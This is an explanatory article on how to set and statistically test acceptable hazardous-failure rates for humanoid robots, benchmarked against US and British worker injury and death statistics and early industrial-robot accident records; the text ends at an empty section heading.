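# Acceptable failure rates for robots, measured against human injury rates

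## What a failure-rate target for a robot is

A failure-rate target for a robot is a limit on how often the machine may make errors that could injure someone, usually stated per hour of operation. Railways and chemical plants have worked to such limits for decades. The limits are much less settled for learned robots, whose actions come from a policy trained on data rather than from hand-written rules. It is also harder to check whether a learned robot meets a limit. An engineer can read a rule and predict what the machine will do, but can often do little to check a trained policy except run the robot and count the failures.

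Most of the current argument concerns humanoids, which companies are starting to move out of fenced cells and into the aisles where people work. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives as its bottom line that "a robot should never harm a human". This is a reasonable aspiration but an unusable requirement, because no finite amount of testing can show that the rate of harm is zero. Whoever approves a robot for work near people therefore accepts some rate above zero, whether or not they write it down.

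A failure-rate target starts with a tolerable harm rate, meaning the maximum acceptable number of injuries of a stated severity per hour of robot operation. Choosing this rate is a value judgement, and the injury record of human workers is one obvious benchmark. Engineers then convert the harm rate into an allowed rate of hazardous failures, which is higher because most failures that could hurt someone do not. The conversion depends on facts about the workplace that are often poorly known. From the allowed rate, testers use statistics to calculate how many hours the robot must run, and how few hazardous failures it may have in that time, to give good reason to believe it meets the limit.

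### Task failure, hazardous failure and harm

Suppose a humanoid robot in a warehouse carries plastic bins from a shelf to a conveyor, and one bin slips from its gripper. If the bin lands at the robot's feet in an empty, fenced cell, the robot has failed at its task and some goods break. If the bin falls from shoulder height into an aisle that workers use, the slip is also a hazardous failure, an error that could injure someone. It counts as one even if the aisle was empty at the time. If the bin breaks a passing worker's foot, the failure has caused harm.

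A robot can have a hazardous failure without failing at its task. It can deliver every bin on time and still swing an arm through a space where someone's head might have been, and a record of completed tasks would not show this.

The link between hazardous failure and harm is a multiplication:

harm rate = hazardous failure rate × share of hazardous failures that injure someone

If the tolerable rate were, for example, one foot fracture per million robot-hours, and one in 20 bins dropped into the aisle broke someone's foot, the robot would be allowed to drop a bin into the aisle once per 50,000 hours. (Engineers who design safety functions sort such rates into bands called integrity levels.) The one-in-20 share depends on the warehouse as well as the robot. If the manager sends twice as many people down the aisle, the share may rise to one in ten, and the same robot would then have to drop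 bins no more than once per 100,000 hours. The calculation covers only fractures; adding bruises or deaths to the same target requires weighting one injury against another.

The limit above is far stricter than what is expected of robots on ordinary tasks. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they set a minimum success rate of 90% for grasping a rigid object with one arm, and 85% if the object is fragile or easily deformed. A robot that just met the 90% minimum and made 100 grasps an hour would fail ten times an hour, or 500,000 times in 50,000 hours. The limit allows no more than one of those failures to endanger anyone. Better grasping alone is not enough, since a 99% success rate still leaves 50,000 failures. Most of the protection has to come from how low the robot carries the bin, which route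 it takes, whether it stops when a person approaches, and whether people can get near it at all.

Cutting the power usually makes an industrial arm safer, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. *Built for the Real World*, by Agility Robotics, the Oregon company that makes the humanoid Digit, describes this problem in the field. The robot would fall when it lost communication with an external safety controller the company had added, which created risks the company had not previously accounted for. Agility later put a safety computer on board and gave the robot a controlled stop. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid's weight at 66 kg, and one that collapses may trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath. A list of hazardous failures for such a robot should cover falls, including those caused by its own emergency stop.

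### Rate, exposure and whose risk it is

A rate is the number of events divided by exposure, the amount of activity during which the events could have happened. Exposure here is measured in hours, and a target has to specify whether it counts robot-hours or the hours people spend near robots.

If the warehouse has 50 robots and each runs for 4,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 200,000 robot-hours a year. At one injury per million hours, the expected number of injuries is 0.2 a year, or one every five years. Individual risk is the yearly chance that one particular person is killed or injured. If 40 workers share the exposure equally, each has a risk of one in 200 a year. If one worker stands at the conveyor where the robots unload and has half the exposure, that worker's risk is about one in ten, even though the robots are the same. If the owner doubles the fleet and keeps the same staff,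 everyone's individual risk roughly doubles while every robot still meets its hourly target.

Societal risk concerns events that harm many people at once. An average of 0.2 injuries a year could mean one person hurt every five years, or ten people hurt in a single accident every fifty years. The hourly rate is the same in both cases, so a target stated only per hour does not distinguish between them. The second pattern is a realistic possibility for robots, since a whole fleet may run the same software.

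### How many hours of testing a target demands

The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution. If hazardous failures occur at a constant average rate λ per hour, and independently of one another, then the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them in *n* hours is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ*n*) (λ*n*)^*k* / *k*!

When a test has no failures, *k* is zero and the formula simplifies to e^(−λ*n*), the probability of no failures in *n* hours if the true rate is λ per hour. This probability is 5% when λ*n* is about 3, and a higher rate would make it lower. So by what is called the rule of three, if no failures occur in *n* hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n* per hour.

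To support a limit of one hazardous failure per 50,000 hours, the warehouse robot therefore needs to run for 150,000 hours without one. Demonstrating the harm rate directly would mean running robots among people for three million hours without an injury. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Launches Digit 5* that the company's newest robot has a 20-hour working day. Fifty robots on that schedule would finish the shorter test in 150 days and the longer one in a little over eight years. This difference is the practical reason for counting hazardous failures instead of injuries, but the method relies on the one-in-20 share being right.

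A test that allows no failures is also hard for a good robot to pass. A robot whose true failure rate was exactly at the limit would average three failures in 150,000 hours and would pass only 5% of the time. A robot with a quarter of that failure rate would still fail the test slightly more often than it passed. A manufacturer can plan for this by allowing one failure in a longer test, which raises the requirement from 150,000 hours to about 237,000.

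Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but gives no injury count. Even if there were no injuries, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the injury rate at one per 21,700 hours. The record therefore could not rule out a robot that injures someone about once every eleven years of full-time human work, at 2,000 hours a year. The imaginary target above was about 46 times stricter than that bound.

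That bound depends on the model's assumptions, including a constant failure rate. If the rate drifts during a test, the bound still applies to the average over the test, but it can't be relied on to predict the rate afterward. This is a problem for learned robots because their makers keep retraining them, and a robot with a new policy is in some respects a new machine with no test hours. Agility Robotics thinks makers should monitor deployed robots for model drift and for conditions that nobody anticipated during development, among other things.

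The hours also have to be independent. Fifty robots running the same policy under the same skylight glare may all misjudge the same step, so 50 robot-hours collected that way can provide little more information than one.

Test conditions must also match use, and this is the biggest weakness of the 65,000 hours. Every Digit that Agility had deployed before its newest model worked behind physical barriers. Those hours may provide a good deal of evidence about how often the older robots fell or dropped things, but almost none about what happens when a person walks past.

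### Standards and deployment in late 2026

Agility unveiled the Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. It weighs 284 pounds, nearly twice as much as the average humanoid, and can lift 50 pounds. Koetsier reports early access from mid-2027 and wider availability late that year. Agility intends the robot to share space with people at a safe distance and without barriers, which it calls cooperative safety. The robot uses AI to detect people nearby and then stops, sits down or moves out of the way, with an independent safety controller as backup. Agility has a commercial reason to avoid barriers. Its chief business officer told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 enclosure. In the multiplication above, a fence keeps the share of failures that injure someone close to zero, so a robot that fails fairly often can still have a low harm rate. Without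 the fence, a low harm rate depends mostly on a low failure rate.

The rules for such robots are still in draft. ISO, the international standards body, is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Novanta, a supplier that sits on the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025. By June 2026 the standard had reached the committee-draft stage, when national members comment on the text. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a human operator. A different standard, ISO 13482 for service robots, covers homes and shops, and the final draft of its second edition was in the approval phase in June 2026. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday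 Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

On 23 November 2026, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US federal research institute, asked for public comment on the safety of humanoid robots. Its notice contains eight questions, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). One is what tests or measures would show how safe the robots are under realistic working conditions. NIOSH will take comments until 22 February 2027 and proposes no new rules. It is asking because humanoids may walk, work autonomously and run software that changes, which raises questions that experience with fixed industrial robots may not fully answer.

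China is moving faster, at least in the number of standards. A draft Chinese guideline calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, covering test methods and safety governance among other things, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In early December the industry ministry also opened a week of comment on plans for mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety, as 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The ministry also aims for the capacity to deploy on the order of 10,000 humanoids. If 10,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, even one injury per million hours would mean 20 injuries a year.

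None of these initiatives, as their sponsors and the press describe them, sets a numerical limit on harm, though a regulator elsewhere may have adopted one. The Chinese standards due in April include numbers for grasping success, the delay between sensing and movement, and speed near people. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. Beijing Daily calls that speed a safety red line. The limit probably reduces injuries, because a slow robot gives people more time to step aside and hits them less hard, but it does not specify how many injuries would be acceptable.

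## Turning occupational injury statistics into hourly rates

Injury statistics for human workers are a natural starting point for setting a robot's acceptable failure rate. The US figures are convenient because they divide injuries by hours worked, just as a robot's harm rate divides injuries by hours of operation. The data on nonfatal injuries and illnesses come from a survey of employers, and the data on deaths come from a separate census.

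### How the US counts cases

Federal rules require employers to log a work-related injury or illness if, broadly, the worker needed more than first aid, missed work or could not do their normal job. Each logged case is called a total recordable case. Every year the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys private employers about their logs and estimates national totals. Its latest report, *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), estimates that there were 2,414,200 cases in 2025. Of these, 842,500 kept the worker off the job for a day or more. In another 558,300, the employer moved the worker to a different job or restricted their duties, and the remaining million or so cases were milder.

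Deaths get much closer scrutiny. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) reports 5,070 deaths, which staff identified by reviewing more than 25,500 documents from sources such as coroners, police, compensation agencies and safety regulators. They confirmed the link to work from multiple documents for all but 34 of the deaths. The count includes 888 self-employed people, whom a survey of employers misses.

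The 2024 census is still the latest. A Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calendar, last modified in February, lists 16 December 2026 as the publication date for the 2025 death count, but in its November release the agency said only that it would announce a date.

### From cases per 100 workers to cases per hour

The survey's published rate comes from this formula:

incidence rate = (cases / hours worked) × 200,000

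The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. One full-time equivalent worker (FTE) is therefore 2,000 hours, and dividing a published rate by 200,000 turns it back into cases per hour. For 2025 the rate was 2.3 recordable cases per 100 FTE:

2.3 / 200,000 = 0.0000115 = 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

That is one case per 87,000 hours, or about one every 43 years of full-time work. Death rates use a base of 100,000 FTE, which is 200 million hours, so the 2024 rate of 3.3 converts as follows:

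3.3 / 200,000,000 = 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

The last column of the table applies the rule of three to each rate.

| US measure | Published rate | Per hour | One per | Event-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable cases, 2025 | 2.3 per 100 FTE | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 87,000 hours | 261,000 |
| Cases with days away from work, 2025 | 0.8 per 100 FTE | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 250,000 hours | 750,000 |
| Injuries in warehousing and storage, 2025 | 4.4 per 100 FTE | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 45,000 hours | 136,000 |
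| Deaths, 2024 | 3.3 per 100,000 FTE | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ | 61 million hours | 182 million |

Fifty robots working 20 hours a day would accumulate the hours in the first row in under nine months and those in the second in about two years. The last row would take them 500 years. Even 10,000 robots working 2,000 hours a year each would need nine years without a death. A manufacturer can therefore test directly whether its robots injure people less often than work in general does, but until it has sold a very large number of them, it has to infer the risk of death from less serious events.

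All these rates measure how often workers are injured during their own hours of work. They don't measure how often workers injure somebody else, which may be more relevant for a robot.

### Why Britain's death rate is so much lower

The benchmark also depends heavily on the country. *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives a provisional count of 126 workers killed in the year to March 2026, or 0.37 per 100,000 workers. The US rate is about nine times as high.

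Some of that gap arises because Britain divides by the number of people in work, including part-timers, while the US divides by full-time equivalents. The choice makes little difference to the US rate. The National Safety Council's *Work-related Fatality Trends* puts the US workforce at about 162 million in 2024, which would make the rate 3.1 per 100,000 workers instead of 3.3 per 100,000 full-time equivalents. Converting the British rate to an hourly one requires an assumption about working time. At 2,000 hours a year, 0.37 per 100,000 is 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and at 1,600 hours it is 2.3 × 10⁻⁹.

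Definitions matter more, because the British count leaves out suicides and workers who die in traffic on public roads, in aircraft or at sea. The US census includes all of these deaths when they are related to work, along with homicides and drug overdoses in the workplace. It also breaks deaths down by cause, so readers can remove one group at a time and scale the US rate of 3.3 down in proportion.

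| US deaths included, 2024 | Number | Per 100,000 FTE | Multiple of British rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 5,070 | 3.30 | 8.9 |
| Without roadway incidents | 3,924 | 2.55 | 6.9 |
| Also without aircraft and water vehicles | 3,763 | 2.45 | 6.6 |
| Also without homicides and suicides | 3,030 | 1.97 | 5.3 |
| Also without overdoses | 2,620 | 1.71 | 4.6 |

By this calculation, differences in definition explain a little over half of the gap between the two rates. The definitions are still only roughly matched. Britain excludes only certain violent deaths, so excluding every homicide may remove too many deaths. But the last row still includes 369 pedestrians hit by vehicles, some of them presumably on public roads. Without any of them, the multiple would be 4.0.

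The Health and Safety Executive's *Comparisons of work-related fatal injuries between Great Britain and other countries* (2026) adds road deaths to the British figures and uses a model to adjust for each country's mix of industries. Using data from 2012 to 2023, its statisticians estimated the US fatal injury rate at 4.42 times Britain's (95% confidence interval 4.21 to 4.64). They could not reliably adjust for suicides and violence, and they describe the results as indicative. Homicides, suicides and overdoses made up 23% of US work-related deaths in 2024. If the share was similar in the earlier years, removing them would lower the multiple to about 3.4.

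So the true US death rate is probably still higher than the British one, perhaps three to five times as high. A robot that killed people as often as American work does would look acceptable beside the US average and very dangerous beside the British one. Whoever sets a target has to say which country's record it is based on and which causes of death it includes.

### Problems with the benchmark

The employer survey misses injuries that employers don't log. A worker who fears losing shifts may not report a strained back, and a supervisor may decide that a cut needed only first aid. Gelman (2026), in *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*, a post on a workers' compensation law blog, questions whether the falling US totals still reflect the injuries that happen at work. The National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* estimates that 3.95 million work injuries led to a medical consultation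 in 2024, while the employer survey counted 2.34 million injuries that year. The totals differ by 1.6 million partly because the Council uses a wider definition and the survey total covers only private industry, so the difference is not a count of unreported cases.

Researchers can estimate the missing cases by comparing two lists, such as the survey and workers' compensation claims. Suppose that in one town the survey picks up 60 injuries, the claims files contain 70, and 42 appear in both. The survey caught 42 of the 70 injuries in the claims files, or 60%. If it catches the same share of all injuries, the true total is 60 / 0.6 = 100, of which 12 are on neither list. The method assumes the lists are independent. They often aren't, because an employer who discourages workers from reporting an injury probably also discourages them from claiming compensation for it. This makes the estimate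 too low.

Under-reporting makes the benchmark stricter than it appears. If employers logged only half of all recordable cases, the true human rate would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a robot that matched the published figure would injure people half as often as human work does. This safety margin exists only if all injuries caused by the robot are counted. A company that records every contact from the robot's sensors will find far more minor injuries than one that waits for workers to complain, so its robot will look worse. Deaths are a more reliable basis for comparison because they are hard to hide and the census does not rely on employers alone.

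Illnesses distort the total in a different way. Recordable cases fell by 9% between 2020 and 2025, but injuries rose by 9%, probably in part because people worked more hours after the pandemic. The whole decline came from illnesses, because employers had logged Covid-19 as a respiratory illness and respiratory cases dropped from 428,700 to 17,500. Illnesses still accounted for about half of the fall in cases between 2024 and 2025. Robots do not transmit Covid-19, so the better benchmark is the rate for injuries alone, which was 2.2 per 100 FTE in 2025, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Excluding illnesses makes little difference now, but they made up a fifth of all cases in 2020.

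Whether an injured worker stays home depends partly on whether the employer can offer lighter duties, so counting only cases with days away from work can leave out non-trivial injuries too. Among couriers and messengers, cases with a job transfer or restriction rose by 47.5% in 2025, while total cases rose by 11.4%. Counting these cases along with those involving days away from work avoids some of this problem. Across private industry, the two groups total 1.3 cases per 100 FTE, or 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

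Averages also hide the differences between tasks. The warehousing rate covers everyone on the payroll, from people who lift boxes all day to people who schedule deliveries. A target based on the death rate for transportation and material moving occupations, where a humanoid that carries bins would seem to belong, would mostly reflect the danger of driving a truck. That group had 12.5 deaths per 100,000 FTE in 2024, nearly four times the national rate, but 798 of its 1,391 deaths were among drivers of heavy trucks. Only 234 were among material movers, whose work is closer to the robot's.

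The rates also change from year to year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) shows a US death rate between 3.3 and 3.7 in every year from 2015 to 2024, so the choice of year can move a target by 12%. Injury rates in a single sector can shift faster. In manufacturing the recordable rate fell from 2.7 to 2.5 in one year, and in real estate it rose from 1.6 to 2.0. Britain's death rate is noisier because it is based on fewer deaths. With 126 deaths, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 105 to 150, or 0.31 to 0.44 per 100,000 workers. The British regulator publishes five-year averages for this reason. It would be better to base robot targets on such averages too, because a robot judged against single-year rates could pass one year and fail the next without any change in its behaviour.

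### Injuries that involve robots

The US census release has no separate line for robots. The nearest category is workers struck, caught or compressed by running powered equipment, which killed 213 people in 2024. That is 0.14 deaths per 100,000 FTE, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour of human work. The rate for all causes is 24 times as high because it includes truck crashes, falls from roofs and shootings. A maker could therefore truthfully say that its robot was no more dangerous than work in general, even if the robot killed up to 24 times as often per hour as running machinery does now.

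Most of what is known about robot injuries comes from case reports and small series. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, investigated the first publicly documented robot death in the United States. In July 1984 a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience entered the working area of a hydraulic robot, apparently to clear scrap metal from the floor. The robot pinned him against a steel post that the plant had installed to stop the arm from swinging too far. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and he died five days later. He had finished a week's training on the robot three weeks before the accident. *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), NIOSH's safety alert about the death, suggests that he presumed the space behind the robot was safe because it lay outside the arm's reach.

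The robot was following its programmed path, so this death would not count as a hazardous failure if that term is defined as a robot error. The four Japanese deaths that Sanderson and colleagues review were similar. One man climbed a safety fence, another climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part, a third restarted the robot before he was clear of it, and the fourth victim was still within reach of a welding robot when a colleague switched it on. These accidents happened because people entered a space that was supposed to be empty. A humanoid in a shared aisle will normally have people nearby, so a target that counted only robot errors would miss a kind of accident that has already killed people.

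Hardly any of the early studies give enough information to calculate a rate. The exception is a Swedish figure, cited by Sanderson and colleagues, of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. If we guess that each robot ran for 2,000 to 4,000 hours that year, the rate was one accident per 80,000 to 160,000 robot-hours. This is close to the current US figure of one recordable case per 87,000 hours of human work, though the Swedish accidents may have differed in severity from recordable cases. In a separate series of 36 Swedish injuries, 14 happened during normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or set-up. Robots probably spent far more time in normal operation, so an hour of maintenance work was presumably much more dangerous.

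An American car company recorded 16 non-fatal robot accidents in about 24 years. At the Swedish rate, 1,000 robots would have had 25 accidents a year. Either the company had few robots for most of that period, or it was much safer, or it recorded far fewer of its accidents. There's no way to tell which without the number of robots and the rules for recording accidents.

The same gap limits later work. In *Working Safely with Robot Workers*, Murashov, Hearl and Howard summarise a 1987 analysis of 32 robot incidents, in which the victims were 23 line workers, six maintenance workers and three programmers. These counts alone can't support their conclusion that line workers are at greatest risk, since a plant may have many more line workers than programmers. The findings on causes are more useful. Poor workplace design contributed to 20 of the incidents and human error to 13. In 56% of cases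 the robot trapped the person, and in the rest it struck them.

The largest series, from Korea, is in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, which covers 369 reported accidents between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured their operators, or about 34 a year. Manufacturing accounted for 355 of them and had 89% of the country's industrial robots, so it had roughly three times as many accidents per robot as other sectors. That ratio is uncertain because only 14 accidents happened outside manufacturing, and accidents per robot are a poor guide to accidents per hour if factory robots run for longer.

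These records concern industrial robots, most of which worked in enclosures or behind guards, so the records can't be applied to humanoids that walk among people. Warehouses would be a better guide, because many already use mobile robots on a large scale. But the federal survey publishes rates by industry, and the figure of 4.4 injuries per 100 FTE combines warehouses with and without robots. A useful comparison would need injury logs from both kinds of warehouse, along with workers' hours and tasks. It would also have to separate injuries caused by contact with a robot from strains that workers suffer because robots bring them goods faster.

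## Injuries workers suffer and injuries they cause to others

Worker injury rates mostly measure harm that workers suffer while doing their own jobs, whereas a robot's harm rate measures only harm to others. A warehouse worker who strains their back lifting a box adds to the warehouse's injury rate, but a robot that wears out a joint lifting the same box does not, unless the failure injures someone.

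In 2023 and 2024, US private employers reported about 2.98 million injury and illness cases that kept workers at home or changed their duties, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Overexertion, repetitive motion and related bodily conditions caused 32%, contact incidents 29%, and falls, slips and trips 24%. The National Safety Council's *Top Work-related Injury Causes* lists non-violent contact with another person under contact incidents, along with contact with animals, falling objects, running machinery and equipment that isn't running. The national totals therefore don't show how often one worker injures another.

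### A benchmark for harm to others

The injury rate in US warehouses is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour of work. Assume for the moment that a colleague's action causes 5% of those injuries. The like-for-like benchmark for a robot is then

2.2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

or one injury per 909,000 hours. A robot that only matched the ordinary warehouse rate would hurt the people around it twenty times as often as the worker it replaced. The stricter figure is also much harder to demonstrate. Fifty robots working 20 hours a day would need 136 days without an injury to support the warehouse rate, and seven and a half years to support the like-for-like one.

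The 5% is a guess, but Oregon publishes enough detail to check whether it is reasonable. The State of Oregon's *Accepted disabling claims by accident or exposure event, Oregon 2020-2024* sorts 21,749 workers' compensation claims from 2024 by what happened. Another person hurt the worker by accident or with unclear intent in 197 of them, and more than a third of those injuries happened in sport or training. A vehicle struck the worker in another 273. Together these are 2.2% of the claims.

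That share is probably too low, because it leaves out injuries that workers cause through objects. If one worker knocks a box off a shelf and it lands on another, the records normally list the box as the source of the injury. The State of Oregon's *Accepted disabling claims by accident or exposure event and source of injury* has 2,519 claims from workers struck by objects or equipment, and only eight list another person as the source. Attributing every injury from a falling, rolling, flying or swinging object to a colleague raises the share to 9.3%, which is too high because workers also drop objects on themselves. Adding everyone who tripped over an object, which somebody presumably left there, raises it to 12.6%. Trips matter for robots too, because a bin that a robot drops in an aisle may injure someone an hour later.

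The table applies each share to the warehouse rate.

| Injuries attributed to a colleague | Share | Benchmark per hour | Times stricter than the warehouse rate | Injury-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental injury by a person, or struck by a vehicle | 2.2% | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 46 | 6.3 million |
| Assumed share | 5% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 2.7 million |
| People, vehicles and all moving objects | 9.3% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 | 1.5 million |
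| Also objects that people tripped over | 12.6% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 1.1 million |

So 5% is plausible, but it could be wrong by a factor of about two and a half in either direction. These shares also describe Oregon's whole economy, and warehouses may differ. The State of Oregon's *Accepted disabling claims by industry (NAICS) and source of injury or disease* lists 731 warehousing claims from 2024. Containers and furniture were the source of 312, the worker's own movement or posture of 190, and vehicles of 66. None had another person as the source. If we treat the 731 claims as a random sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the true share of such injuries. Warehouse workers who hurt their colleagues apparently do so through the things they move and the vehicles they drive. The container claims probably include many back strains as well as injuries from boxes that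 someone else dropped, and we can't separate them.

Another person was the source of 9.4% of all Oregon claims, according to the State of Oregon, but that share overstates how often people injure workers by accident. Of those 2,039 claims, 880 were for violence and 197 for accidental injuries. Many of the rest were probably strains from lifting or supporting patients, where the other person did nothing wrong. An older national table from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, for 2017, supports this reading. Other people were the source of 7.2% of cases with days away from work, but two thirds of those people were patients. Without patients, the share was 2.3%, and almost half of those injuries were intentional.

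The benchmark should exclude violence. Including it would allow robots more accidents because some people commit assaults. The National Safety Council's *Assault at Work* counts 77,780 US cases in 2023 and 2024, and 470 deaths in 2024.

### How the share changes with severity

A hazard's share of nonfatal injuries can't be used as its share of deaths. The National Safety Council's *Pedestrian Vehicle Incidents* counts 15,520 cases in 2023 and 2024 in which a vehicle struck a worker on foot, or 0.5% of the national total. But the 369 workers killed this way in 2024 made up 7.3% of all work-related deaths. If a regulator multiplied the overall death rate by 0.5% to set a limit for these deaths, the limit would be 14 times too strict.

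Forklifts show the same pattern more weakly. They were the source of 0.8% of cases and 1.7% of deaths in the National Safety Council's count, which does not separate drivers from the people they hit. Non-violent contact with another person killed only six US workers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but a heavy machine can easily kill someone by bumping into them. A 284-pound humanoid carrying a 50-pound load is much lighter than a forklift but much heavier than most workers, so it may collide with people less often than a person does and still do more damage.

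### Members of the public killed by work in Britain

The US census of work deaths counts only workers, so it leaves out a passer-by killed by a falling load. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also counts members of the public, defined as people who were "not directly working themselves at the time" (HSE, 2026). It provisionally counted 104 members of the public killed in work-related accidents in the year to March 2026, in addition to the 126 workers. A benchmark based only on workers would miss 45% of these 230 deaths.

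Dividing the public deaths by the size of the workforce gives a rate of harm to others. The British worker death rate of 0.37 per 100,000 implies about 34 million workers, so the 104 public deaths amount to 0.31 per 100,000 workers, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour at 2,000 hours a year, about a sixth below the workers' own death rate. A limit based on deaths caused would therefore be only slightly stricter than one based on deaths suffered, whereas for ordinary warehouse injuries the same change makes the limit perhaps twenty times stricter. The difference in death rates may disappear once workers killed by other workers are added to the deaths caused, since moving vehicles kill an average of 22 British workers a year.

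Few of the 104 deaths are much use in judging a robot that carries bins, though. Railways accounted for 32 and health and social work for 23. Farming had seven, and construction and waste had three each. Excluding railways and health and social work leaves 49 deaths, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour of work, which is between a third and a half of the worker death rate. Most warehouses keep the public out, so the rate for these 49 deaths is more relevant to robots in shops and hotels.

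Like the worker count, this count also excludes deaths in road, air and sea travel, so a cyclist killed by a delivery van would not appear. It omits deaths from occupational disease, and it leaves out patients and service users in English health and social care, whose deaths fall to a different regulator. These omissions make work look less dangerous to outsiders than it is. However, the count also includes deaths that were not caused by a single worker's mistake. A customer who died because a shop had neglected its stairs would probably be counted, though that death would be little evidence of how carefully the staff moved around.

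The number also varies from year to year. It was 96 the year before and 63 in 2020/21, when the pandemic kept people at home. The latest rise of eight is well within chance variation.

### Whether to credit a robot with the injuries it removes

The benchmark so far leaves out the injuries a robot prevents by replacing a worker. When a robot takes over a lifting job, nobody strains their back doing it any more. Counting these avoided injuries in the robot's favor can change whether it passes.

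Suppose a warehouse employs 100 people for 2,000 hours a year each, and replaces 50 of them with robots that work the same 100,000 hours. The robots injure someone once per 200,000 hours, a harm rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Under a total-harm rule, the robots must cause fewer injuries than the replaced workers suffered and caused together. Under a harm-to-others rule, they must cause fewer than those workers caused to other people. With the assumed 5% share, the two rules give opposite verdicts:

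| Accounting rule | Replaced workers, injuries a year | Robots, injuries a year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 2.2 | 0.5 | Passes, with 77% fewer injuries |
| Harm to others | 0.11 | 0.5 | Fails, at 4.5 times the limit |

The rules give different results for every robot with a harm rate between 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The manufacturer of such a robot could truthfully advertise a large safety improvement while the people working beside it became less safe.

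In this warehouse the remaining workers do become less safe. Before the change, the 100 workers had 4.4 injuries a year, so each had a yearly risk of about 4.4%. The 50 who remain have about 2.1 injuries a year from their own work and from each other, assuming that a worker with half as many colleagues is half as likely to be injured by one. The robots cause another 0.5. Total injuries fall by 40%, to about 2.6 a year, but each remaining worker's risk rises to 5.3%.

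The argument for giving robots credit for the worker injuries they prevent is that a strained back hurts as much as a foot broken by a robot. A regulator who looks only at harm to others ignores the strained back. Rejecting these robots would mean accepting 2.2 injuries a year to prevent 0.5, and the people who kept getting hurt could reasonably object.

The main objection is that the risk moves to people who did not accept it and are not paid for it. Someone who takes a lifting job knows roughly what it involves, has some control over how they lift, and earns a wage for doing it. A colleague in the next aisle, who agreed to work beside people, takes on a new risk at the same pay when the robots arrive and can do little about it except stay out of the way. A delivery driver who walks through the building may not know the robots are there.

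A defender of the credit might reply that it is easy to overstate how freely workers accepted the old risks, because many take warehouse work for lack of anything better and never see its injury rate. They might add that the colleague in the next aisle is also an employee, with a wage and usually some insurance against injury. This reply is somewhat persuasive for injuries to staff but almost irrelevant to injuries to visitors, and regulators often set stricter limits for the public than for workers.

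The credit has two other problems that don't depend on consent. The first is that its size depends on how dangerous the old job was for the worker, which has nothing to do with bystanders. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the 2025 rate of recordable cases in finance and insurance at 0.3 per 100 full-time workers, against 4.4 injuries in warehousing. Under the total-harm rule, the same robot walking past the same number of people could injure about 15 times as many in a warehouse as in a bank.

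The other problem is that the replaced workers usually take other jobs. If all 50 found jobs with the average injury rate for private industry, they would have about 1.1 injuries a year between them, which would cancel half of the credit. The full credit would stand only if other people would otherwise have done those jobs and been hurt just as often.

The credit is easiest to defend when the robots prevent injuries to the same people they put at risk. Suppose the warehouse keeps all 100 workers and the robots take over the heaviest lifting, which prevents a quarter of the 4.4 injuries. If the robots still cause 0.5 injuries a year, each worker's risk falls from 4.4% to 3.8%. But with twice as many people around, the robots might injure twice as many, and the risk would be 4.3%, barely an improvement. A warehouse that keeps its staff therefore has a reason to accept a somewhat looser limit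 on harm to others, provided it can show from its own injury log that lifting injuries have gone down.

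## Positive risk balance and the choice of human comparison group

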